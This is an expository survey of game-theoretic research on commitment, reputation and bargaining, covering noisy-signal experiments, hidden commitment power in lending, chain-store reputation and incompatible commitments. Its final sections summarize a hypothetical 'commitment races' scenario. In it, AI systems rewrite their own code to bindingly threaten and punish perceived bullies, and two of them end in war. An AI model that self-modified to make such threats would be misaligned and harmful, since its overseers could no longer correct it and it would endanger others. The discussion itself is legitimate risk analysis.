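Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that no leaders in the noisy games will commit, but more of them did as they gained experience. Followers mostly trusted the signal. When it indicated a commitment, they refused to yield in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent. They refused in 10.4 percent of cases when the signal was perfect, so noise didn't make them more likely to refuse.

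Oddly, commitment was more common with slight noise than with none. Many leaders with the perfect signal switched for no apparent reason, so Huck and Müller thought the students in that group had understood the game by the second round and got bored. Only three of the group's 23 decisions not to commit followed a bad experience with committing. Huck and Müller said some leaders might also have been trying to be fair.

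Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players may have settled on the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favored. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it, but very few followers received the other signal, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether they randomized as the theory requires. A simpler explanation is that followers believed the signal and leaders learned to take advantage of that. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covered four signal qualities and again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

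The first round may be the better guide for a party that faces a stranger only once. With a 90 percent accurate signal, only 10 of the 31 leaders committed in that round, which is closer to Bagwell's prediction. But 11 of the 13 followers who saw a signal of commitment yielded, so it was mostly the leaders who hesitated.

Observation costs seem to have a similar effect. In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarize, commitment kept its value when the cost of observing it was small and lost it when the cost was large. Theory had predicted that even a tiny cost could eliminate that value.

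### Doubting the other side's word

A follower who sees a commitment clearly may still doubt that the leader will keep it. A party's commitment power is how much it would lose by breaking its word, and often only that party knows this. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks whether a party with high commitment power can benefit from it when the other side doesn't know it is high.

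In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. Each unit lent is worth 2 to the borrower. She can repay the loan with interest, or default and let a court hand her endowment to the investor. Her endowment is the only thing she can lose, so a richer borrower has more commitment power.

Lending an amount *i* also costs the investor *i*²/2. If he is sure of repayment, his profit at interest rate *r* is *ri* − *i*²/2, which is highest when *i* equals *r*. At 50 percent interest, for example, he lends 0.5.

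Suppose a strong borrower has an endowment of 0.8 and a weak one has 0.1. If the investor knows each borrower's type, the strong borrower offers 50 percent interest. She borrows 0.5, which is worth 1 to her, and repays 0.75 because defaulting would cost her 0.8. Her profit is 0.25. The weak borrower can't credibly promise to repay more than 0.1, so she offers about 9.2 percent, borrows 0.092, and earns 0.083.

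When the endowments are private, the weak borrower wants to imitate the strong one. If an offer of 50 percent convinced the investor that he was dealing with a strong borrower, the weak one could borrow 0.5, default, lose her 0.1 and keep a profit of 0.9. She is willing to promise a high rate because she doesn't intend to pay it. The investor therefore can't treat the offer as proof of strength.

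The investor might still lend cautiously. If 80 percent of borrowers are strong and every borrower offers a 50 percent return, the investor does best by lending 0.2. A strong borrower repays 0.3 and earns 0.1, while a weak one defaults and earns 0.3. Both earn more than the 0.083 that a known weak borrower would. The investor also does better, with an average profit of 0.04 instead of about 0.004.

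This arrangement lasts only as long as the investor assumes that anyone who offers a different rate must be weak. In 1987, the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a limit on such suspicions, called the Intuitive Criterion. If one type could gain from making an unexpected offer and another would lose by making it no matter what the recipient concluded, the recipient should not attribute the offer to the second type.

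Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers 19 percent. At that rate the investor will lend at most 0.19, even if he is certain of repayment. A weak borrower who got this much would default and earn 0.28, less than the 0.3 she already makes, so she has no reason to make this offer. A strong borrower would repay and earn about 0.154, more than her current 0.1, because she pays much less interest on almost the same loan. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower is strong. Every strong borrower then wants to offer 19 percent, and the arrangement at 50 percent breaks down.

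Strong borrowers can't settle at 19 percent either. If they all offered it, the investor would know that anyone offering another rate was weak, and a weak borrower who did so would earn only 0.083. She would do better to copy the 19 percent offer and default, which would earn her 0.28. So although a strong borrower can leave an arrangement in which the weak one is doing well, the weak one will join any new arrangement she sets up.

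In the only remaining outcome, strong and weak borrowers both offer about 9.2 percent, which even the weak borrower will honor, and each earns 0.083. Any other offer that would benefit a strong borrower would benefit a weak one at least as much, so the Intuitive Criterion no longer rules out the investor's suspicion that a borrower who makes such an offer is weak.

| | Weak borrower's profit | Strong borrower's profit |
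|---|---|---|
| Investor knows each borrower's type | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Both offer 50%, and only the strong one repays | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both offer about 9.2%, and both repay | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Li proves this for any number of types. Each earns what the weakest would earn if everyone knew she was the weakest, however rare that type is. A version of the result also holds when default wastes money, as when a government agency that refuses to pay a supplier owes a fine that doesn't compensate him. If the weakest type's terms are worse for her than no deal, nobody trades, including strong types who could have traded if the other side had known their strength.

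Taken literally, this means that a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a weak borrower cuts a strong borrower's profit from 0.25 to 0.083. It is hard to believe that real investors would behave this way, because the result depends on their reasoning carefully about offers that nobody makes. In this example, that reasoning also leaves everyone worse off than lending cautiously at 50 percent. Huck and Müller's students played a different game, but they were willing to take signals at face value, which gives some reason to doubt that people would follow such a long chain of inference.

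The borrower and investor also deal with each other only once, so there is little chance to build a reputation. In repeated relationships, the prospect of future business can make a promise credible. Li contrasts the theorem with models of such relationships by Marina Halac, by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek, and by Matthias Fahn and Nicolas Klein, in which private information does affect the best contract. The equilibrium is also chosen differently in those models, as either the most efficient one or the best one for the party offering the contract. Li attributes the contrast to repetition or to the choice of equilibrium, without settling which matters more.

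### Ruling out the worst case

Li considers whether a rating agency can help a strong borrower who can't signal her strength herself. The agency can credibly publish information about borrowers before they make their offers. In this model, the information helps only if it sometimes rules out the weakest type. A rating that raises the probability that a borrower is strong from 80 to 99 percent doesn't help, because the investor still can't rule out that she is weak.

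Add a third borrower with an endowment of 0.4, who would earn 0.212 if the investor knew her type, and assume that all three are equally common:

| What the rating reveals | Endowment 0.1 | Endowment 0.4 | Endowment 0.8 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Whether the borrower is the strongest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.139 |
| Whether the borrower is the weakest | 0.083 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.169 |
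| Each borrower's exact type | 0.083 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.182 |

With only two grades, the agency should separate the weakest borrower from the other two. This achieves most of what full disclosure would, without having to measure exactly how strong the strongest borrower is. If the model applied to AI developers, an outside evaluator would likewise need to separate the least committed developer from the rest.

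Li shows that when each additional grade costs money, an agency can do no better than to sort borrowers into ordered bands, like the letter grades of Standard & Poor's and Moody's. In the model, every borrower in a band gets the terms appropriate to the weakest borrower in it. A borrower near the top of her band therefore gains nothing from becoming a little stronger unless it moves her into the next one. Raising the minimum endowment would help all of them. If a law set it at 0.4, for example, even the profit of a borrower with 0.8 would rise from 0.083 to 0.212 without any rating.

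## Can doubt about a player's type make its stance binding?

Li's strong borrowers do no better than the weakest because each makes a single offer to an investor who can't tell them apart. A party that faces many opponents in turn, or the same one for a long time, can sometimes benefit from such doubt. If its opponents think it may be a type that never yields, it can gain by acting like that type, even though nothing stops it from yielding.

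### The chain-store game

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 0 and the chain earns 2. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives the rival 0.5 and the chain 0, or it can start a price war, which costs the rival 0.5 and the chain 1. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

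The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, fighting early entrants won't deter later ones. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, which makes a price war in the 19th town pointless too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because fighting the first entrant or two seems like the obvious way to scare off the rest.

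In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson in one paper, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in another, resolved the paradox by letting the rivals be slightly unsure of the chain's type. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is a tough type that always fights. A rival that expects a price war with probability *q* earns 0.5 − *q* on average by entering, so it stays out if *q* is above 0.5.

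The last rival therefore enters unless it is at least 50 percent sure that the chain is tough. This gives an ordinary chain a reason to fight in the 19th town. If it always fought there, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war, so in equilibrium it fights just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's belief to 50 percent. If the 19th rival believes the chain is tough with probability *p*, the total chance of a price war is 2*p*, and that rival stays out if *p* is above 25 percent. The cutoff halves with each extra town, to 12.5 percent with three towns left and about 0.8 percent with seven left. A 1 percent doubt is therefore enough to keep rivals out of the first 14 towns, and an ordinary chain earns 28 instead of 0.

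The chain never fights in those towns, and its rivals never become more convinced that it is tough. They stay out because even an ordinary chain would probably fight to protect its reputation. With six towns left, an ordinary chain would share the market about 69 percent of the time, so the next rival enters. Doubt about the chain's type therefore deters rivals at first but doesn't make its stance last.

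Milgrom and Roberts suggested that rivals might have these doubts because the chain could be irrational or have precommitted to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, give the example of a contract that rewards managers for fighting. If a few companies sign such contracts and outsiders can't tell which ones, companies that haven't signed one can benefit too.

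### A guarantee for patient players

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that this advantage is much more general. They considered a long-run player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. The long-run player's Stackelberg strategy is the pure strategy to which it would most like to commit. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always plays this strategy. Then in every Nash equilibrium, the ordinary long-run player's average payoff per round is at least:

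δ<sup>*k*</sup>*v* + (1 − δ<sup>*k*</sup>)*m*

Here *v* is what the player would earn per round if it could commit, and *m* is the worst it can earn in a round. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Opponents can fail at most *k* times to respond as they would to a committed player. The bound *k* depends on their initial beliefs but not on δ, so the guarantee approaches *v* as δ approaches 1.

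The chain store example shows how *k* is determined. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is 50 percent or less. A tough chain is certain to fight, so each price war at least doubles the rivals' belief that the chain is tough. Starting from 1 percent, six price wars raise that belief to at least 64 percent, and then nobody enters. With infinitely many towns, *k* would be 6. The chain's guaranteed minimum average would be 1.82 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5 the guarantee is worthless, because it falls below the 0 that the chain could earn by always sharing.

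The result requires more than patience. According to Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, it can fail if there are several long-run players or if the opponents' payoffs depend directly on the long-run player's type. A patient opponent is harder to influence because, if he fears that yielding now will lead to worse treatment later, he may keep resisting a stance that he expects to continue.

Levine and Fudenberg also noted that the result needs modifying when the players move in turn, since opponents may not see what the long-run player would have done. This doesn't hurt the chain, because any rival that doubts its toughness can enter and find out. It is a much bigger problem for someone who wants a reputation for being trustworthy.

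Reputations can also be temporary, as Mailath (2007) explains in *Reputation Effects*, discussing his work with Martin Cripps and Larry Samuelson. When opponents see only imperfect signs of what a player does, an ordinary player with a good reputation is tempted to cheat occasionally. Evidence of this builds up, and in the long run the opponents learn the player's type.

### When both bargainers may be stubborn

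In the chain-store game, only one side has a reputation to protect. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied the case where both do. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must divide a surplus worth 1. The landlord demands a share *d*<sub>L</sub> and the tenant demands *d*<sub>T</sub>, which together exceed 1. Each may be a stubborn type that never accepts less than its demand. An ordinary bargainer can concede at any time and take what the other's demand leaves, but delay makes any share worth less.

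An ordinary bargainer could also suggest a compromise. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, this gains her almost nothing over conceding, so her only real decision is how long to wait before she concedes. Offering a compromise reveals that she isn't stubborn, and the other side can then hold out as though he were stubborn.

Suppose the tenant considers waiting a little longer. Conceding now would give her 1 − *d*<sub>L</sub>, so waiting costs her *r*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>L</sub>) per unit of time, where *r*<sub>T</sub> is her discount rate. If the landlord concedes while she waits, she gets *d*<sub>T</sub> instead, a gain of *d*<sub>L</sub> + *d*<sub>T</sub> − 1. In equilibrium the landlord concedes at the rate that makes the expected gain equal the cost:

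λ<sub>L</sub> = *r*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>L</sub>) / (*d*<sub>L</sub> + *d*<sub>T</sub> − 1)

If he conceded faster, she would wait, and if he conceded more slowly, she would give up at once. The same formula with the roles reversed gives the tenant's rate. When both demand 0.6 and discount at a rate of 1, each concedes at a rate of 0.4/0.2, or 2.

Only ordinary bargainers concede, so anyone who holds out looks more and more likely to be stubborn. If the landlord is stubborn with probability 0.1 at the start, the probability after he has held out for time *t* is 0.1*e*<sup>2*t*</sup>, which reaches 1 when *t* is about 1.15. If the tenant starts at 0.01, her probability would not reach 1 until *t* is about 2.30.

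But both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. If the landlord's reputation reached 1 first, an ordinary tenant would see that waiting was hopeless and concede. An ordinary landlord would expect this and stop conceding just beforehand, so he couldn't have been conceding at a steady rate.

The tenant therefore has to make up the difference at the start by giving way at once with probability 0.9. Stubborn tenants never do this, so they account for 0.01 of the remaining 0.1 probability. A tenant who still holds out is now stubborn with probability 0.1, the same as the landlord. An ordinary landlord gets 0.58 on average and an ordinary tenant gets 0.4, although the landlord cannot bind himself and is ordinary nine times out of ten.

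The next table keeps the landlord's chance of being stubborn at 0.1 and varies the tenant's:

| Chance that the tenant is stubborn | Who gives way at once, and how often | Ordinary landlord's average | Ordinary tenant's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Tenant, 99% | 0.598 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | Tenant, 90% | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | Tenant, 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | Landlord, 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

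Small differences matter so much because both reputations grow at the same exponential rate, which keeps the ratio between them constant. Even with chances of 0.001 and 0.0001, when both bargainers are almost certainly ordinary, the tenant would give way at once 90 percent of the time. When the reputations are equal, neither has a reason to give way first, and delay wastes a fifth of the pie.

(The tenant gains nothing by raising her reputation from 0.001 to 0.1. She only makes the landlord worse off.)

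### Why modest demands are stronger

A bargainer can make up for a weaker reputation by asking for less. Suppose the landlord demands 0.7 and the tenant 0.5. The landlord now has more to lose by waiting, so the tenant must concede faster to keep him willing to wait, and this makes her reputation grow faster. He concedes at a rate of 1.5 and she at 2.5. If he starts with a reputation of 0.1 and she with 0.01, the tenant still gives way at once 54 percent of the time. But if they start with 0.001 and 0.0001, the landlord gives way at once 75 percent of the time. The contest lasts longer when both start with little reputation, which gives the tenant time to overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

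Abreu and Gul also let the bargainers choose which stubborn type to imitate. If there are many possible demands, and stubborn types become very rare on both sides at a similar rate, the delay disappears and each bargainer's share depends only on how patient the two are. Two equally patient bargainers each get half. If the tenant discounts the future twice as fast as the landlord, the landlord gets two-thirds.

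*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys variants of the model. In one, by Shinsuke Kambe, each bargainer starts out ordinary but may become attached to a demand after making it. The bargainers choose demands that add up to 1 and would leave neither ahead in the contest, so they agree immediately. If the landlord's chance of becoming attached is 0.1, the other bargainer's is 0.01, and they are equally patient, the landlord gets two-thirds. If the chances are 0.001 and 0.0001, he gets only 0.57.

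Outside options can make a stubborn reputation useless. Suppose the landlord and tenant both demand 0.6, but each could get 0.45 elsewhere. Either would leave once convinced that the other was stubborn, because a stubborn opponent offers only 0.4. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed that ordinary bargainers then have no reason to look stubborn, so they settle at once on the terms they would have reached without doubts about each other's type. This objection is weaker if some stubborn types demand less, since their demands may be worth accepting.

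All these calculations assume that both sides share a prior. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a more cautious calculation by Wolitzky, which assumes only that the opponent acts rationally on some belief about the bargainer's strategy. A bargainer with probability *z* of becoming committed to an announced demand can guarantee herself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*) against an uncommitted opponent. That is about 0.30 when *z* is 0.1 and 0.18 when *z* is 0.01. To secure it, she has to announce a demand for that share now, plus compensation for any delay.

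In another paper, Wolitzky considered people who imitate a stubborn type for a long time but eventually give in to any demand. If these imitators are more common than people who are really stubborn, an opponent should wait for a bargainer who seems stubborn to give in.

It also isn't clear where stubborn types come from. Basak (2022), in *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information*, derives them from politics. A leader whose voters would treat a large compromise as a betrayal gains nothing from making one, so refusing is rational. If her opponent may not know what her voters think, she can exaggerate their anger. When this doubt is small enough, the leaders settle almost immediately on the terms they would have reached without it. But Basak finds that for any given doubt, however small, voters who are sufficiently intolerant of compromise can still cause a delay.

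### Bargaining against a stubborn computer

Researchers can create stubborn types in the laboratory instead of guessing how common they are. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) built an experiment around Abreu and Gul's model. Two bargainers made their demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed until someone conceded. In some sessions, subjects didn't know whether they faced another subject or a computer that always made the same demand and never conceded. In a control treatment, the opponent was always another subject.

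Subjects who might be facing a computer chose the computer's demand more often than those in the control treatment. This supports the model's central idea, since these subjects were free to yield but imitated an opponent that couldn't. Embrey and colleagues also found that some subjects opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with the computer's. An evolutionary model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi predicts such people. It implies that wherever some bargainers always insist on more than half, others will always ask for just the remainder.

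The details fit the model less well. Many subjects asked for an equal split instead of imitating the computer, and disagreements lasted longer than the model predicts. People may stubbornly hold out for an equal split because they think it is fair, which would make the true mix of types different from the one the experimenters programmed. This could also explain some of the extra delay, but so could subjects misjudging how long to hold out.

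In a later experiment, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarize, Heggedal and colleagues added outside options. Subjects then imitated the computer's aggressive demands less, as Compte and Jehiel's argument implies. But they walked away too often, so bargaining was no more efficient.

### Where reputation runs out

Schmidt (1993), in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game*, studied a seller with private costs who bargains a fixed number of times. If the seller's discount factor is above 0.5, he can credibly threaten never to accept less than his highest possible cost, even if his actual cost is low. Unlike Li's borrowers, he can insist on the terms of the toughest type. But his threat stops being credible shortly before the end, when he has too little future business left to protect.

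*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) models a seller's reputation for honesty. She meets a series of buyers, who each decide whether to trust her. If a buyer trusts her, she earns 1 from low effort and less from high effort. How much less depends on a cost that only she knows, but every type of seller would rather cheat the current buyer.

Suppose buyers will trust her only if they think high effort is at least 50 percent likely. A seller's cost of high effort is either 0.2 or 0.6:

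| Cost of high effort | Best average payoff if buyers know the cost | Best average payoff if they don't | Payoff if she could commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

A patient high-cost seller benefits because buyers may take her for a low-cost one, but she still earns less than if she could commit. The low-cost seller doesn't benefit at all. These are the best outcomes. In the worst equilibrium, no buyer ever trusts the seller, so she never gets a chance to show high effort and earns 0. This equilibrium would survive even if the seller might be a type that is always honest, because buyers who stay away would never discover her honesty. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a rival that mistakenly thinks the store is soft will learn otherwise by entering.

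The chain store's own reputation is also less secure than it looks. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether a company would choose to become the tough type if it could. In their model, the tough chain differs from an ordinary one only in its ability to commit to a plan for every town. It doesn't enjoy fighting, and it chooses the most profitable plan. Its rivals receive a report of the plan, and the report is almost always accurate.

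If the tough chain's plan includes at least one price war, there is a last town where it would fight. An ordinary chain would share that market, because fighting there couldn't deter anyone later. The tough chain would drop that fight from its plan unless the threat of it kept the town's rival out. But if following the plan in earlier towns were enough to keep this rival out, an ordinary chain would follow it there too. The rival then couldn't tell from the chain's record which type it faced, and would enter.

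The reports don't help either. An ordinary chain can announce the same plan as a tough one, and rivals who are already sure of the plan will dismiss a report that contradicts it as a mistake, as in Bagwell's game. The only equilibrium is therefore the one Selten found, in which every rival enters and the chain never fights.

Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that randomize, but concede that these might preserve some value, as they do in Bagwell's game. Their result also requires that no chain fights for reasons of its own. A few owners who hated competitors enough to fight however much they lost would probably restore Kreps and Wilson's answer, much as Maggi's unusual leaders restore the value of commitment. If so, an ordinary company's reputation depends on there being others whose toughness isn't a calculated choice.

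### Reputations for restraint

Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each decides every season whether to respect a quota. Each earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both respect the quota than if both overfish. A reciprocator respects the quota as long as the other company does, and a racer never respects it willingly. An ordinary company might hope to profit by acting like a reciprocator, just as the chain store profits by acting tough.

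Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee doesn't help here. An opponent that cares only about the current season will overfish even if it is certain that the company will hold back, so a reputation for restraint is worthless against it, and the best commitment is to overfish. Restraint can benefit the company only if its opponent cares about future seasons, a case the guarantee doesn't cover.

Even so, a reputation for reciprocity can work. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in a 1982 paper that a small chance of facing a reciprocator can lead two ordinary players to cooperate in all but a limited number of rounds, even when both know when the game will end. Each player holds back because overfishing would reveal that it isn't a reciprocator and end the other's cooperation.

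This reputation is hard to start once both companies are overfishing. A reciprocator overfishes because the other company does, so it looks exactly like a racer. To show the difference, one of them has to hold back for at least a season without knowing whether the other will follow. An occasional mistake can help, because if one company respects the quota by accident and the other then holds back too, the first has some evidence that its rival is a reciprocator.

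A reputation for restraint also lasts only while it is worth more to the player than what the player would gain by giving it up. Suppose overfishing would bring an ordinary company a one-time gain of 5 but lose it 1 in every later season. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses have a present value of 9, so the company holds back. If a rare run of valuable fish raised the gain to 20, it would overfish. Its neighbor could not have predicted this from years of restraint in ordinary seasons, because an ordinary company and a true reciprocator behave the same way until the valuable fish arrive. An AI developer's record of restraint may be equally uninformative if the developer has never had to give up a decisive lead.

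## What happens when both sides commit before they know of each other?

The company with the charging plug had reason to commit early because its rival might otherwise commit first. If the rival reasons the same way, both may commit before either learns what the other has done. Two commitments are incompatible if keeping both leads to an outcome neither side wants, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken throw away their steering wheels.

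### Why both may try

Suppose a brother and sister inherit an estate worth 1. They will split it equally unless one of them has become bound to take everything, in which case the other gets nothing. If both are bound, they fight in court until the estate is gone. An attempt to become bound succeeds with probability 0.5, and neither finds out about the other's attempt until it is too late to respond. The sister's average payoffs are:

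| | Brother attempts | Brother abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sister attempts** | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| **Sister abstains** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If both siblings try to commit, the sister has a one-in-four chance of being the only one to succeed, which gets her the whole estate (1), and a one-in-four chance that both fail, which gets her half (0.5). Otherwise she gets nothing, so her average is 0.375. If she abstains while her brother tries, she gets half the estate when he fails, for an average of 0.25. She also does better by trying if he abstains. The same is true for him, so both try and average 0.375, although each would have had 0.5 if neither had tried.

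The brother and sister keep trying to commit because attempts sometimes fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and her brother makes one, the sister gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2 by also attempting rather than holding back. That gain is 0.125 when *q* is 0.5. If attempts always succeeded and she expected her brother to make one, she would get nothing whether or not she tried, so even a small legal fee would deter her.

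Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied bargainers who can commit at a small cost. When attempts never fail, they found three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict. In the siblings' case, if a commitment that never fails costs 0.01 and neither sibling knows who will give way, each attempts it 98 percent of the time in equilibrium, and they end up in court 96 percent of the time. When attempts can fail, as Dutta summarizes the result, both sides try to commit to the whole pie, so there is always some chance of deadlock.

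### When backing down has a price

The siblings' chance of success is fixed, whatever they demand. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each bargainer instead chooses whether to stick to a demand after privately learning what it would cost to back down. Crawford found that deadlock can occur in equilibrium and is unavoidable when a high cost is unlikely. Dutta reproduces these results in a slightly simpler model, in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie.

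Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a 10 percent chance of being unable to back down. If both demand half, they agree at once. But the seller could demand 0.54 instead. A buyer who can back down would then get at least 0.46 by doing so. If she held out for 0.5, she would average at most 0.45, because she would get nothing whenever the seller couldn't back down. She therefore backs down.

| Who is stuck | Probability | Seller gets |
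|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Only the seller | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Only the buyer | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 |

The seller gets about 0.515 on average, so he has a reason to ask for more than half, even though doing so creates a 1 percent chance that both sides lose everything. Dutta shows that if the chance of being stuck is below 50 percent, every equilibrium involves some risk of deadlock. At higher chances, an equilibrium with incompatible demands still exists, even when both sides are almost certain to be stuck.

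Dutta gets a different answer when each side's loss from backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn these losses almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. These conditions fit many political disputes. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, nobody could be sure whom the public would support. Huge rallies then showed that Hazare would lose more by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way.

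Suppose a union demands 0.8 of a surplus and an employer demands 0.6, and backing down will cost each the same amount. Giving in would leave the union with 0.4 minus the cost and the employer with 0.2 minus the cost. If the cost turns out to be 0.3, the union prefers giving in to a deadlock and the employer doesn't, so the employer gets its 0.6. If the cost is below 0.2, both prefer giving in to a deadlock, but Dutta shows that a little uncertainty about the exact cost leads the side with the higher demand to give in.

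Each side therefore wants to ask for less than the other, and incompatible demands can't last in equilibrium. When the two sides' costs are independent, deadlock is possible only if a cost is more likely to fall below some level than it would be if all costs were equally likely. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, bargainers have no such reason to ask for less, because a large demand is as likely to hold as a small one.

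Deadlock also disappears if both sides know the penalties for conceding from the start and those penalties rise with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, finds that the two sides' demands then add up to exactly the amount being divided. If each side loses 1 for every unit it concedes, on top of the unit itself, either could end up with anything from one-third to two-thirds of the total. If each loses 10 per unit, the range narrows to between 48 and 52 percent. Raising only one side's penalty shifts the range in that side's favor. Stronger commitments can therefore change who gets what without causing waste, provided that neither side is in doubt about them.

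### Weak and temporary commitments

In May 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labor rules. In July, he accepted pension cuts and labor market reforms in return for a rescue package of 86 billion euros. Tatur uses this case in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* to ask why anyone would make commitments that will probably fail.

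In his model, each bargainer can attempt a commitment that has only a small probability of working. The other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If neither side is committed, they can settle midway between their demands. When the probability of success is small enough, both attempt to commit to slightly incompatible demands and then compromise if they can. For example, if two equally placed bargainers each have a 2 percent chance of being committed, each demands 51 percent of the surplus. They reach a deal unless both are committed, which happens once in 2,500 negotiations.

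As the commitments become weaker, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. But if one side is three times as likely to be committed as the other, it still gets close to three-quarters of the surplus, even when both are almost certainly uncommitted. In Kambe's model, where bargainers can outlast each other, a threefold difference stops mattering as the probabilities approach zero. The effect of a relative advantage in commitment therefore depends on whether the negotiation is a single exchange of demands or a long contest of patience.

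The two sides make incompatible claims whether their attempts to commit are weak, as in Tatur's model, or stronger, as in the siblings' case. The siblings lose a quarter of the estate on average because they each claim all of it and their attempts often work. Tatur's bargainers lose almost nothing because they ask for little more than they expect to get.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that fade at random times. The two sides start with incompatible offers and agree only when one side's commitment has faded. The faster commitments fade, the more equal the agreement is.

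In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), commitments last for only one round, and agreement is immediate. The first proposer has no reason to commit, since it can see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that much. The responder knows this and commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather grant than wait. With many possible rounds and a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the responder gets about 53 percent. The two sides avoid incompatible commitments because both know whose turn it is to propose, whereas strangers who commit independently have no agreed order of moves.

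When everyone must consent to a deal, adding parties makes conflicting commitments harder to avoid. *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* (2020) finds that once such a group is large enough, no equilibrium has compatible commitments, but that under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

### Commitment races

The bargainers in these models understand the game before they commit. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about parties that commit before they have thought the game through. He uses the term "consequentialists" for agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls such an agent a "bully" because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and a "coward" because it gives in to credible threats, even those made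 just to exploit it.

When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible. An agent is first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, and the other learns of its commitment before making a choice. Because this order depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, two agents can commit "at the same time" even years apart, if each commits without knowing of the other.

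Kokotajlo recognizes that agents also have a reason to learn and think before doing anything drastic. They would do better as a group if they all waited, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He worries that this pressure leads them to commit much earlier than would otherwise be wise, so that even very capable agents might make their most important commitments while they still know little.

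In his main example, two AI systems try to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory for a while, then modifies itself to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

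Two reasonable standards can conflict. For example, suppose the systems have to divide 10 units of a resource and get nothing if they fight. System A could use all 10, but system B can use at most 5.

| Standard of fairness | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 3.33 |

If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, A asks for 6.67 and B for 5. Each asks only for what it considers fair but sees the other as a bully.

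Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could commit itself far more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and that it might care less about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made the threat binding.

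Kokotajlo presents this tentatively and says he isn't certain that it is a big problem. How big it is depends largely on what the agents expect of each other. Early threats work against responsive types, but an agent that expects to meet many unresponsive ones has good reason not to make them. People and animals have learned over a long history to resist exploitation, and AI systems trained on human behavior may pick up some of the same habits. But a stubborn defense against bullies is itself an early commitment, and two such defenses collide in Kokotajlo's example.

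### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Some researchers hope that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid these races by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence, even if the evidence now makes another action look better.

The usual illustration is a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, but only if she correctly predicted that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, you lose $100 by paying and gain nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Most people would want to commit to that policy if they could. An updateless agent pays without needing a separate commitment.

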